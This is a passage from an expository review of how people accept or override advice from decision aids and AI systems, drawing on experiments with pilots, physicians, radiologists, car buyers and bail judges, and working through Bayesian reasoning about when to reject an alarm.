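If the design made no difference, and five of these twenty pilots were going to choose the eastern route whichever group they were in, random assignment would still split them at least as unevenly as four to one about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, p = 0.30). Combining the two groups that could get a route from the computer does not help much, since seven of twenty against one of ten gives p = 0.21. With only ten pilots in a group, the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost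 zero to 45% for sketching, and from 12% to 74% for automatic suggestions.

The paper ends by citing a design's ability to "induce 40% of the pilots studied" to select a poor plan. That figure also overstates the design's effect, because one pilot in ten chose the same route with no suggestion. Even if the counts are taken at face value, the design accounts for at most 30 percentage points.

Layton and colleagues use think-aloud records as well as counts. In these records, individual pilots reject the western route for one reason and return to the computer's suggestion, which would be informative even if the totals had been equal. The records cannot show how common this pattern is among pilots in general. They are also better evidence of what a pilot thought about than of what he did not, since he may consider a forecast's uncertainty without mentioning it.

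The experiment gives good evidence that the design of an aid affects which options users examine and what they ask about them. It also gives weak evidence, from a single case, that automatic suggestions increase the number of bad decisions.

### Where the planner helped

In Case 2, the sketching pilots did worse. The flight was from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, and storms again blocked the way. The southern storm cell looked smaller, which made the southern route tempting, but that route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nine of the ten pilots with constraints went north, as did all ten with automatic suggestions.

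Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds. The pilots with constraints checked even less. Only three of the ten looked at the winds, and the group mostly chose well because the computer had offered a good route. Pilots who accept a suggestion without much checking save fuel on a day like this one but run into trouble on a day like the one in Case 3.

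The statistical evidence for this benefit is little stronger than the evidence for the harm. Layton and colleagues report p < 0.044 from a chi-square test, which is unreliable with such small counts. An exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.09.

The pilots who sketched also had difficulties in Case 3. One went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others each made six attempts before settling on a route, which could be a serious problem in a real cockpit when time is short.

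Whether the automatic design is worth having depends on how often the planner's advice is bad and how much harm follows when a pilot takes it. As a rough illustration, treat the counts as if they were exact. On ordinary flights like the one in Case 2, sketching wastes an average of 1.2% of a flight's fuel (40% of pilots times 3%). On flights like the one in Case 3, automatic suggestions make the bad route 30 percentage points more likely. If $q$ is the share of flights on which the planner's advice is bad, and $H$ is the average harm from flying the bad route, measured in flights' worth of fuel, the two designs break even when

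$$0.3\,q\,H = 0.012\,(1-q).$$

If the advice is bad on one flight in a hundred, sketching is better once the average harm exceeds about four flights' worth of fuel. If it is bad on one flight in a thousand, the threshold is about 40 flights' worth. An encounter with a severe storm could easily do more harm than that, but most aircraft that took the gap might get through without trouble, so even an airline that knew $q$ would find it hard to work out which design is better. The calculation also leaves out the pilot's time and assumes he must choose one design for all flights.

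### When pilots disagree about the goal

In the last case, on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the pilots had to get past a single thunderstorm near Dallas. The computer suggested going north of it. A southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots' rule of thumb is to pass a storm on the upwind side. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and three kept to the original track at a higher altitude.

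Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the northern route, compared with five in each of the other two groups, a difference well within what chance would produce. The disagreement within every group is more interesting. The ten pilots who went south thought the extra distance from the storm was worth the time and fuel. Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide who was right. It is therefore hard to label an override in Case 4 corrective or detrimental.

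Pilot C8 was among those who chose a southern route. The computer had suggested the northern route twice, under two different settings, but he rejected it after considering the forecast's uncertainty. A computer's suggestion evidently does not stop every pilot from considering uncertainty.

### The repetition with dispatchers

Pilots share route planning with dispatchers, who work for the airline on the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, using the same software and procedure. The study examined when computer-generated routes improve or worsen a dispatcher's planning, and how they change the dispatcher's thinking.

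Smith and colleagues considered the two groups together in their 1997 analysis of brittleness. They concluded that a computer's recommendation can significantly affect a person's decision if she sees it while she is still evaluating the problem herself. It can influence both how she assesses the situation and how she evaluates the alternatives. The pilots' records contain an example of each. In Case 1 the suggested route kept pilots from looking closely at the storms, and in Case 3 it was what they fell back on when they had rejected the alternative.

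A recommendation can therefore weaken the user judgment that is supposed to catch its errors. The dispatchers' results make it less likely that this effect is limited to pilots, but the dispatchers used the same planner, so their results cannot show whether other kinds of aid have the same effect.

The pilot results give less support to the idea that seeing the computer's route early is what matters. Pilots in the constraints group saw a computer route only when they asked for one, and could look at the weather first. Yet nine of ten pilots in each of the two groups took the computer's route in Case 1, and the groups differed by only one pilot in Case 3. Having a computer route at all may matter more than having it at the start. A direct test of timing would need another group of pilots who chose their own plan before the computer showed them anything.

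## How well users tell wrong advice from right

The airline pilots met only one bad suggestion in four cases. That is enough to show how a person comes to accept bad advice, but not how well people tell it from good advice. A pilot who distrusted every computer route would have looked like an expert in Case 3, where the suggestion was bad. To measure how well users tell the two apart, researchers need many cases of both right and wrong advice, and they need to count correct decisions separately for each kind.

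An override rate counts correct and mistaken rejections together. Suppose a hospital's software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, and the doctors override 80 of every 100 warnings. If 80 of the warnings were needless and the doctors dismissed exactly those, they responded correctly to every warning. If only 60 were needless, they dismissed at least 20 warnings they should have heeded. The override rate is 80% in both cases. To find out which is true, someone has to check the patients' records and judge whether each warning was needed.

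Counting how often people agree with an aid has a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should. They point out that agreement alone does not show whether the user was right before seeing the advice, or whether the advice changed anything. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so much of what researchers know about this skill comes from people new to the task.

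### Four ways of showing advice about used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted how often participants accepted and overrode both right and wrong advice. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. The participants had all bought or evaluated used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each saw 16 real listings, with photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

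| Share of all trials | The advice was right (75%) | The advice was wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant accepted it | 54.2% (correct acceptance) | 15.3% (overreliance) |
| The participant overrode it | 20.8% (detrimental override) | 9.7% (corrective override) |

Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 out of 25) and 28% of the right advice (20.8 out of 75), so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. If they had overridden the same number of trials at random, they would have rejected wrong advice in 7.6% of all trials instead of 9.7%.

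Participants rejected wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, but because right advice was three times as common, their overrides did more harm than good. Only about one override in three corrected a mistake. Participants decided correctly in 63.9% of trials, whereas accepting every verdict would have given 75%.

The researchers also tested whether a more informative display would help. They randomly assigned 60 people to each of four versions. One version showed only GPT-5.1's overall verdict. Another also showed two more verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. The other two added a short written explanation of each verdict to these two displays.

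| What participants saw | Right advice they overrode | Wrong advice they overrode | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 32% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 28% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 28% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 23% | 35% | 66.9% |

Judged by the last column, the fullest display is the best. But people who saw it simply agreed with the advice more often. Compared with the plainest display, acceptance of right advice rose by 9.6 percentage points and rejection of wrong advice fell by 8.4 points. Weighting each change by how common that kind of advice was gives the gain in accuracy:

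$$0.75 \times 9.6 - 0.25 \times 8.4 \approx 5.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The gain from the fuller display depends on the aid being right most of the time. The display would make decisions worse if people changed their behaviour in the same way on cases where the advice was right less than about 47% of the time, such as those a brittle aid's designers did not foresee.

The written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from about 70% to 75%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 40% to 38%, a change well within chance. The difference between these two effects was also within chance, so Mishra and colleagues do not claim that explanations helped people tell wrong advice from right. An experiment of this size could have missed a small improvement.

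Showing users separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications made a difference only when the two agreed, and even then it did not always help. Participants who saw the agreement accepted 80% of right advice, compared with 71% for those who did not see it, but they correctly overrode only 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. When the verdicts conflicted, participants who could see the conflict overrode wrong advice 47% of the time, and those who could not did so 46% of the time.

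People apparently treated the agreement as confirmation, although in this study it did not make the advice more likely to be right. The researchers had selected the listings so that GPT-5.1 was right 75% of the time whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a deployed system, disagreement may well predict errors, and users who learn the outcomes of their decisions might discover that. These participants received no feedback, so the study shows only that people initially misread such a display.

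### Physicians and a language model's own mistakes

The car buyers saw the advice from the start, so nobody knows what they would have decided without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 exam-style questions alone first. The physicians then saw answers from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change their own. The researchers did not plant any errors in CORA's answers.

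The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. How well they judged the advice is clearest in the decisions where only one of them, the physician or CORA, was right at first. In 171 decisions CORA was right and the physician was wrong, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 (64%). In 48 decisions the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 (65%). In these decisions, the physicians misjudged CORA's advice about a third of the time, whether it was right or wrong.

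Like the car buyers, the physicians would have done better by always accepting the advice. They would have got 171 of these 219 decisions right, instead of 141. Judging from the counts, CORA alone was right on about 87% of all the questions. This is a weak argument for removing the physician, because the questions came from public test sets that the underlying model may have seen in training. Such questions are about as well suited to an aid as any could be.

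The physicians' judgment of the citations made a large difference to what they did next.

| First answers | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians almost never accepted a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it. When a citation did seem to support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Unlike the agreeing verdicts on used cars, the citations were a useful clue. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 66% of the others, so the physicians had good reason to give supported answers more weight. But this clue doesn't help users detect wrong answers that come with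 convincing citations, which are the errors they most need to catch.

With only 23 cases, the true rate at which physicians keep a right answer when CORA offers a wrong one that appears supported could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. It is also uncertain whether seeing support leads physicians to believe the answer or believing the answer leads them to see support. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to rate the citations separately from whether they believed the answer, but a physician already persuaded by CORA may find it easier to see support in a passage. An experiment that added and removed supporting citations at random could separate the two explanations.

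### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Good models make few errors, so other researchers add errors themselves. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for one such trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included checking their output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

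NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups opened the recommendations, which were optional. Three physicians graded the participants' reasoning without knowing who was in which group. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

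These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference comes from the other three, where first-choice accuracy with wrong advice available was about 62%. The physicians therefore probably reached the right diagnosis more often than not in those cases.

Because no group worked without AI, the trial does not show how much of the drop was due to physicians being misled. A physician who missed a diagnosis with flawed advice, but would also have missed it alone, lost only the benefit of good advice. The results show that physicians do worse with bad recommendations than with good ones, but not that they do worse than with no recommendations. The flawed advice was also wrong in half the cases. A hospital would not adopt such a tool, and a user who noticed two or three errors in a row might become unusually careful.

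*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Here every physician received the flawed advice, and half also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The other was a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers based this rating on the average of three language models from different families. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

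The result is promising because the cues gave information about whether a particular recommendation was right, unlike the extra verdicts on used cars. However, the physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one worked. The 7.6 points also cover all six cases together, so the physicians may have caught more errors, accepted more of the sound advice, or both.

Specialists are also vulnerable to wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

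| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that observed its radiologists only on those cases could not tell how differently they handle wrong suggestions. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. As in the ChatGPT trial, the comparison is between wrong suggestions and right ones, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of a right suggestion.

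Junior staff may also gain the most from an aid. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less-experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better when they saw a language model's list of possible diagnoses, but specialists did not improve. The gains were much smaller when the model's answers were biased.

### After a long run of good advice

Users of any good aid check it less after a long run of correct advice, and the ten correct mammogram suggestions were a short version of such a run. Human-factors researchers call a harmful lapse in checking "complacency." The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

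Complacency should matter most when an aid gets worse without warning, as the invented route planner did when the company changed its fleet. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed how large such a decline must be before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid. They first got used to an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time, usually over 60 trials. During the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each output and pressed a button marked "Failure" if they thought the aid had got worse. Each person completed 12 such sessions.

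The researchers estimated how much reliability an aid had to lose before half of the participants would have pressed the button to report a problem. After 100 trials, the estimate was 4.6 points for people used to the 90% aid, compared with 2.5 points for people used to the 75% aid. The two groups did not differ reliably during the first 60 trials.

The model that Tan and colleagues fitted to the data suggests a more complicated explanation for this apparent complacency. It also estimates the probability that a typical participant pressed the button within 100 trials for each size of loss, including zero.

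| Fall in the aid's reliability | Reported a failure, used to a 75% aid | Reported a failure, used to a 90% aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People used to the 75% aid noticed small losses more often partly because they were more willing to report a failure. Almost a third of them reported one when nothing had changed. People used to the 90% aid raised far fewer false alarms and did at least as well at detecting the large loss. They seem to have been more cautious about reporting failures but no worse at perceiving them.

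Their task was easier in one respect, because a fall from 90% to 85% raises the expected errors in 100 trials by half, from 10 to 15, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises them by only a fifth, from 25 to 30. Even the larger relative increase is hard to see in 100 trials, because an aid that is still 90% reliable will often make 7 or 13 errors by chance. A user would need a long record to tell decline from bad luck. These participants were in a good position to build one, because they checked every output and knew that a decline was possible. Someone who has stopped checking collects almost no evidence that the aid has changed.

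### Wrong advice, missing advice and plain information

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015) compared this failure with wrong advice in a simulated industrial process. Participants diagnosed faults with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

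Users performed worse both when the aid gave wrong advice and when it stopped giving advice, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Users whose aid stopped mainly took longer, with a modest loss of accuracy, probably because a missing recommendation alerts users that the aid has failed, so they start working on the problem themselves, even if they are out of practice. A wrong recommendation gives no such warning, which is also why "unrecognized response" was MYCIN's safer failure. This result covers only the first failure after a perfect record, and people who have already seen an aid fail may respond differently.

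Users' performance also depends on how much of the task the aid takes over. A hospital program might only highlight abnormal test results, or it might also combine them into a diagnosis, or even recommend a treatment. Eighteen experiments have compared systems that automated more or less of a task. On the whole, people performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to do the task themselves. On a scale from −1 (performance always got worse with each step up in automation) to 1 (it always improved), the average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after a breakdown.

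This trade-off was sharpest where systems moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Six of the experiments included that move, and their averages were 0.68 and −0.90. One explanation is that people who still have to choose the action must keep track of the situation, so they are ready to take over. The pilots who sketched looked more closely at the storms, which fits this explanation.

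The breakdown tests don't show that people are equally bad at catching a wrong recommendation, because the automation in those tests disappeared completely, which is the milder kind of failure. Only nine of the 18 experiments included such a test. Errors from following wrong advice were counted within a broader measure of how well people understood the situation. The average on that measure was −0.29, but results varied. Five experiments found that more automation made understanding worse, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The experiments are fairly good evidence for preferring status information where people may have to take over at short notice, but weaker evidence that it will help people notice bad advice.

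### Right advice that users reject

Users also lose a great deal by rejecting good advice. In the car study, participants rejected right advice (detrimental overrides) in 20.8% of all trials and accepted wrong advice (overreliance) in 15.3%. They rejected only 28% of the right advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice, but detrimental overrides were more common overall because right advice came up three times as often.

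Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, asked participants to decide whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved their performance, but the 60% aid did not. The researchers also compared each result with the best performance possible from combining the aid's information with the participant's own. Participants almost reached this limit with the 60% aid and fell furthest short of it with the most reliable aids.

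A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose signals are present half the time, and a participant's own look leaves her 80% sure that there is none, or odds of 4 to 1 against. The aid reports a signal. If it is right 96% of the time, its report counts as 24 to 1 in favour. Provided that its errors are independent of hers, the combined odds are

$$\frac{24}{1} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{6}{1},$$

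so there is an 86% chance of a signal and she should change her mind. With the 60% aid the report counts only as 1.5 to 1, the chance of a signal is 27%, and she should keep her answer. A person who tends to stick with her own view therefore makes almost the right use of a poor aid and wastes much of a good one.

Users may hold back from following an imperfect aid because they expect automation to be flawless. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, they often underestimate how reliable such an aid is, possibly because of this expectation. Someone with that expectation takes a single error as proof that the aid is defective, even though an aid that is 96% accurate should make about four errors in every 100 cases.

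Some of this reluctance may be more sensible at work than in a laboratory. The aid in the experiment had a fixed reliability of 96%, so participants who distrusted it gave up accuracy. A dispatcher who reads that a planner is 96% reliable does not know whether that figure holds for the truck in front of her. If she follows the planner on ordinary mornings and ignores it when the load is unusual, an audit may find that some of her overrides made things worse, but she could still do better than if she had accepted all of its advice.

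## How to decide whether to reject a particular recommendation

A dispatcher deciding whether to reject a recommendation needs to combine how often such advice is right with what she has noticed herself, and then weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. An alarm is the easiest example to follow because it is either right or wrong.

Suppose a clinic keeps $2,000 worth of vaccine in a freezer. A monitoring program tracks the compressor's electric current. When the pattern looks abnormal, the program sounds an alarm and recommends moving the vaccine to a nearby hospital. The move costs $100 in staff time and transport. One morning the alarm goes off, and the nurse on duty has to decide whether to follow the advice.

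### How often the alarm is right

The program's brochure gives two figures. Its *sensitivity*, the share of failing freezers that set off the alarm, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of sound freezers that do not set it off, is also 90%. It is tempting to conclude that the freezer has a 90% chance of failing, but neither figure means that. The nurse needs the alarm's predictive value, which also depends on the base rate. If freezers like hers are failing on 2% of mornings, then 1,000 mornings look like this:

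| | Freezer failing | Freezer sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right. In general, if $b$ is the base rate,

$$P(\text{failing} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + (1-\text{specificity})(1-b)} = \frac{0.018}{0.018+0.098} \approx 15.5\%.$$

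Most alarms are false because working freezers are much more common than failing ones. If the clinic had an old freezer with a 10% chance of failing, the same alarm would be right half the time.

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. If one bag in a hundred contains a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are correct. In the paper's experiment, 60 people steered a simulated drone swarm while checking its photographs for threats, with help from an imperfect detector. Participants who were told the detector's sensitivity and specificity relied on it less appropriately and scored lower than those who were told its predictive values or its overall share of correct outputs. A likely reason is that converting sensitivity and specificity into a predictive value takes a base rate and some arithmetic,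 and each trial lasted only ten seconds.

### Adding the user's own observation

Before calling for a van, the nurse checks a separate, battery-powered thermometer inside the freezer, which shows a normal temperature. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a freezer stays cold for a while after its compressor starts to fail. Suppose the thermometer reads normal in 90% of sound freezers and 18% of failing ones. The *likelihood ratio* is then 18/90 = 0.2, so a normal reading is a fifth as common in failing freezers as in sound ones.

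To use the ratio, she has to state the chance of failure as odds. After the alarm, the odds that the freezer is failing are 18 to 98. She multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{18}{98} \times 0.2 \approx 0.037.$$

Odds of 0.037 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 3.5%.

A user rarely knows exactly how often she would see a given observation if the advice were right, or if it were wrong, but she can estimate both. If the estimates are about the same, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the observation should not change her mind, however striking it is.

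### What each mistake costs

A probability of 15.5% or 3.5% does not settle what to do. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, write that a rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises her gains or minimises her losses. For an alarm, that means comparing the cost of acting needlessly, $C_{\text{false}}$, with the extra cost of failing to act when action was needed, $C_{\text{miss}}$. If $p$ is the probability that the freezer is failing, moving the vaccine is the better choice when

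$$p \, C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\, C_{\text{false}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Moving the vaccine out of a working freezer wastes $100. Leaving it in a failing one loses $2,000 but saves the $100 moving cost, so it costs $1,900 more than moving it. A miss therefore costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, and the threshold probability of failure is 100/2,000, or 5%.

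If the nurse has only the alarm to go on, she should move the vaccine, even though the alarm is probably false. Once she has seen the thermometer, she should reject the advice, because the chance of losing the vaccine if she leaves it is about 3.5%, which is below the threshold. Leaving it then costs about $71 on average, compared with $100 for moving it. She will still lose the vaccine occasionally, so a detrimental override does not by itself mean that she decided badly.

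The haulage company's limit of 5.6% for the mountain pass comes from the same formula.

The nurse needs much stronger evidence to override this program when it gives no alarm. The odds of failure on such a morning are only 2 to 882, so reaching the 5% threshold would take an observation about 23 times as common with a failing freezer as with a working one. A pool of meltwater on the floor might qualify, but a slightly loud compressor would not.

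In other settings, how bad each error is depends on the user's values. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to weigh the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved well against the harm of releasing someone who commits a crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, points out that lenient and strict judges may weigh these errors differently. Two people can accept the same probability and still disagree about the advice, as the pilots did over the storm near Dallas.

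### Shared errors and double counting

The thermometer helped because it was separate from the compressor's current. The nurse should multiply by 0.2 only if, among freezers in the same condition, a normal reading is equally common whether or not the alarm has gone off.

Suppose instead that the monitoring program relied on a temperature probe, and the nurse checked its alarm against a wall display wired to the same probe, which also showed a warm freezer. If the probe is faulty, both the alarm and the display will be wrong, so the display adds nothing and the chance that the freezer has failed is still 15.5%. If she treats the display as a second, independent instrument with the same likelihood ratio of 9, she will put the chance at 62% and might throw away good vaccine.

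The nurse can also make a mistake with an accurate observation if she counts it twice. Suppose a better program uses both the compressor's current and the battery-powered thermometer to calculate a 15.5% chance of failure. It has already lowered its estimate because the thermometer reads normal. If the nurse multiplies the odds by 0.2 again for that reading, she will get 3.5% and leave the vaccine in a freezer she should have emptied. So before she uses a fact to argue against an aid's recommendation, she needs to know whether the aid has already used it.

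*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically what happens when people treat an aid's advice as independent of evidence they share with it. In the model, the benefit of an aid is the value of the information it adds minus a penalty for using that information badly. If the user and the aid share little evidence, the aid helps even a user who makes this mistake. With a moderate overlap, a weak aid makes her decisions worse than they would be without it, and only a considerably better aid makes up for the penalty. With a large overlap, it is always better for one of them to decide alone than for her to decide with the aid's help.

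These results describe an idealised user, but professionals do make the mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that radiologists treated an AI system's predictions as independent of their own information and also gave the predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but seeing contextual information that the AI system lacked did.

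### Checks when there are no numbers

Most users will never have the sensitivity, base rate and two costs that the calculation requires, but they can ask a few questions to identify many of the cases in which it would favour rejecting the advice.

*Is a decisive fact missing from the aid's inputs?* *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a score that child-protection workers in one American county see when they screen reports of abuse or neglect. The program calculates the score from the family's past records and does not use the facts in the new report. If a teacher describes a fresh injury to a child whose family has no record, the worker has a good reason to set aside a low score.

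*Is an input wrong or old?* Dzindolet and colleagues open with the crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer, which listed the matching beacons with one at Bogotá first. They selected that one, and the plane turned back towards Bogotá and soon hit a mountain. Like the pilots with the flawed route planner, the crew needed to check the new course against something the computer had not used, such as Cali's position ahead of them.

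*Is the case unlike those the aid was built for?* The clinic may have bought a new freezer whose compressor changes speed during the day, which a program developed on older freezers would flag as abnormal. In law, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly argues that judges should be allowed to override an algorithm when the data contain errors or the case has unusual facts that make the algorithm unreliable.

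*Does the aid estimate something other than what the user must decide?* The child-protection score estimates future risk from a family's history, but the legal standard is whether someone's conduct harmed the child or created a substantial risk of imminent harm. Haim and Vaithianathan note that the two do not fully match. A worker can therefore believe that a score of 18 is accurate and still decide that the report does not justify an investigation.

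Another check is worthwhile if it would cost less than the likely error it prevents. If the nurse never looks at the thermometer, she moves the vaccine after every alarm, at a cost of $100 each time. If she looks, she will see a normal reading after about 79% of alarms and leave the vaccine where it is. Her average cost per alarm, including the vaccine she occasionally loses, falls to about $77. Looking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about $23, which it does when it takes only a few seconds. If the thermometer were across town and checking it cost more than that, she should move the vaccine without looking.

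A failed check usually does not show that the opposite of the advice is right. If the nurse finds that a cleaner has unplugged the current sensor, she can learn nothing from the alarm, and her estimate returns to the base rate of 2%. That is below the threshold, so she can leave the vaccine where it is. If the vaccine is in the old freezer, where the base rate is 10%, she should still move it, because that rate is above the threshold even without the alarm.

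These questions are also easy to abuse. Every aid leaves something out, so a user who dislikes its advice can nearly always find a missing fact to justify rejecting it. She can test herself by asking whether she would have given the fact as much weight if it had supported the advice.

### The case against overriding

The psychologist Paul Meehl started a long debate on this subject with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared clinicians' judgments with forecasts from simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all the studies he found.

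Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should drop the prediction. In the terms used for the freezer, the likelihood ratio is close to zero, because people who go to the cinema on a given night have almost never broken a leg that day. But few facts are this decisive, and a person who treats weaker facts the same way will reject good predictions.

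Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the same study, a model trained to imitate the judges, with no knowledge of how defendants later behaved, reduced crime more than the judges did. The likely reason is that the model weighed cases the way the judges usually did, but consistently.

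These comparisons between people and formulas do not show what happens when a person sees the formula's answer and overrides it only in selected cases, which could in principle be the broken legs. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people usually choose these cases badly, citing experiments and evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants. Overrides can also be unfair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

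### Overrides in bail court

The most direct test is in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judge could disagree. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime, so the researchers had a fairly clear standard for judging the results.

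A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated least risky. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done outside, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the records of judges with different release rates.

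Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to override it. Ten percent of the judges did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in its data. The two groups apparently differed in how they used facts missing from that data. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs noted by court staff, which predict more. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they also became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic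 factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

A fact missing from the model helps only if it is also a good predictor. An out-of-state address, for example, has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so knowing it barely changes the prediction. The weaker judges also used facts the model lacked, which complicates the usual reply to Meehl that overrides help when they rest on such facts.

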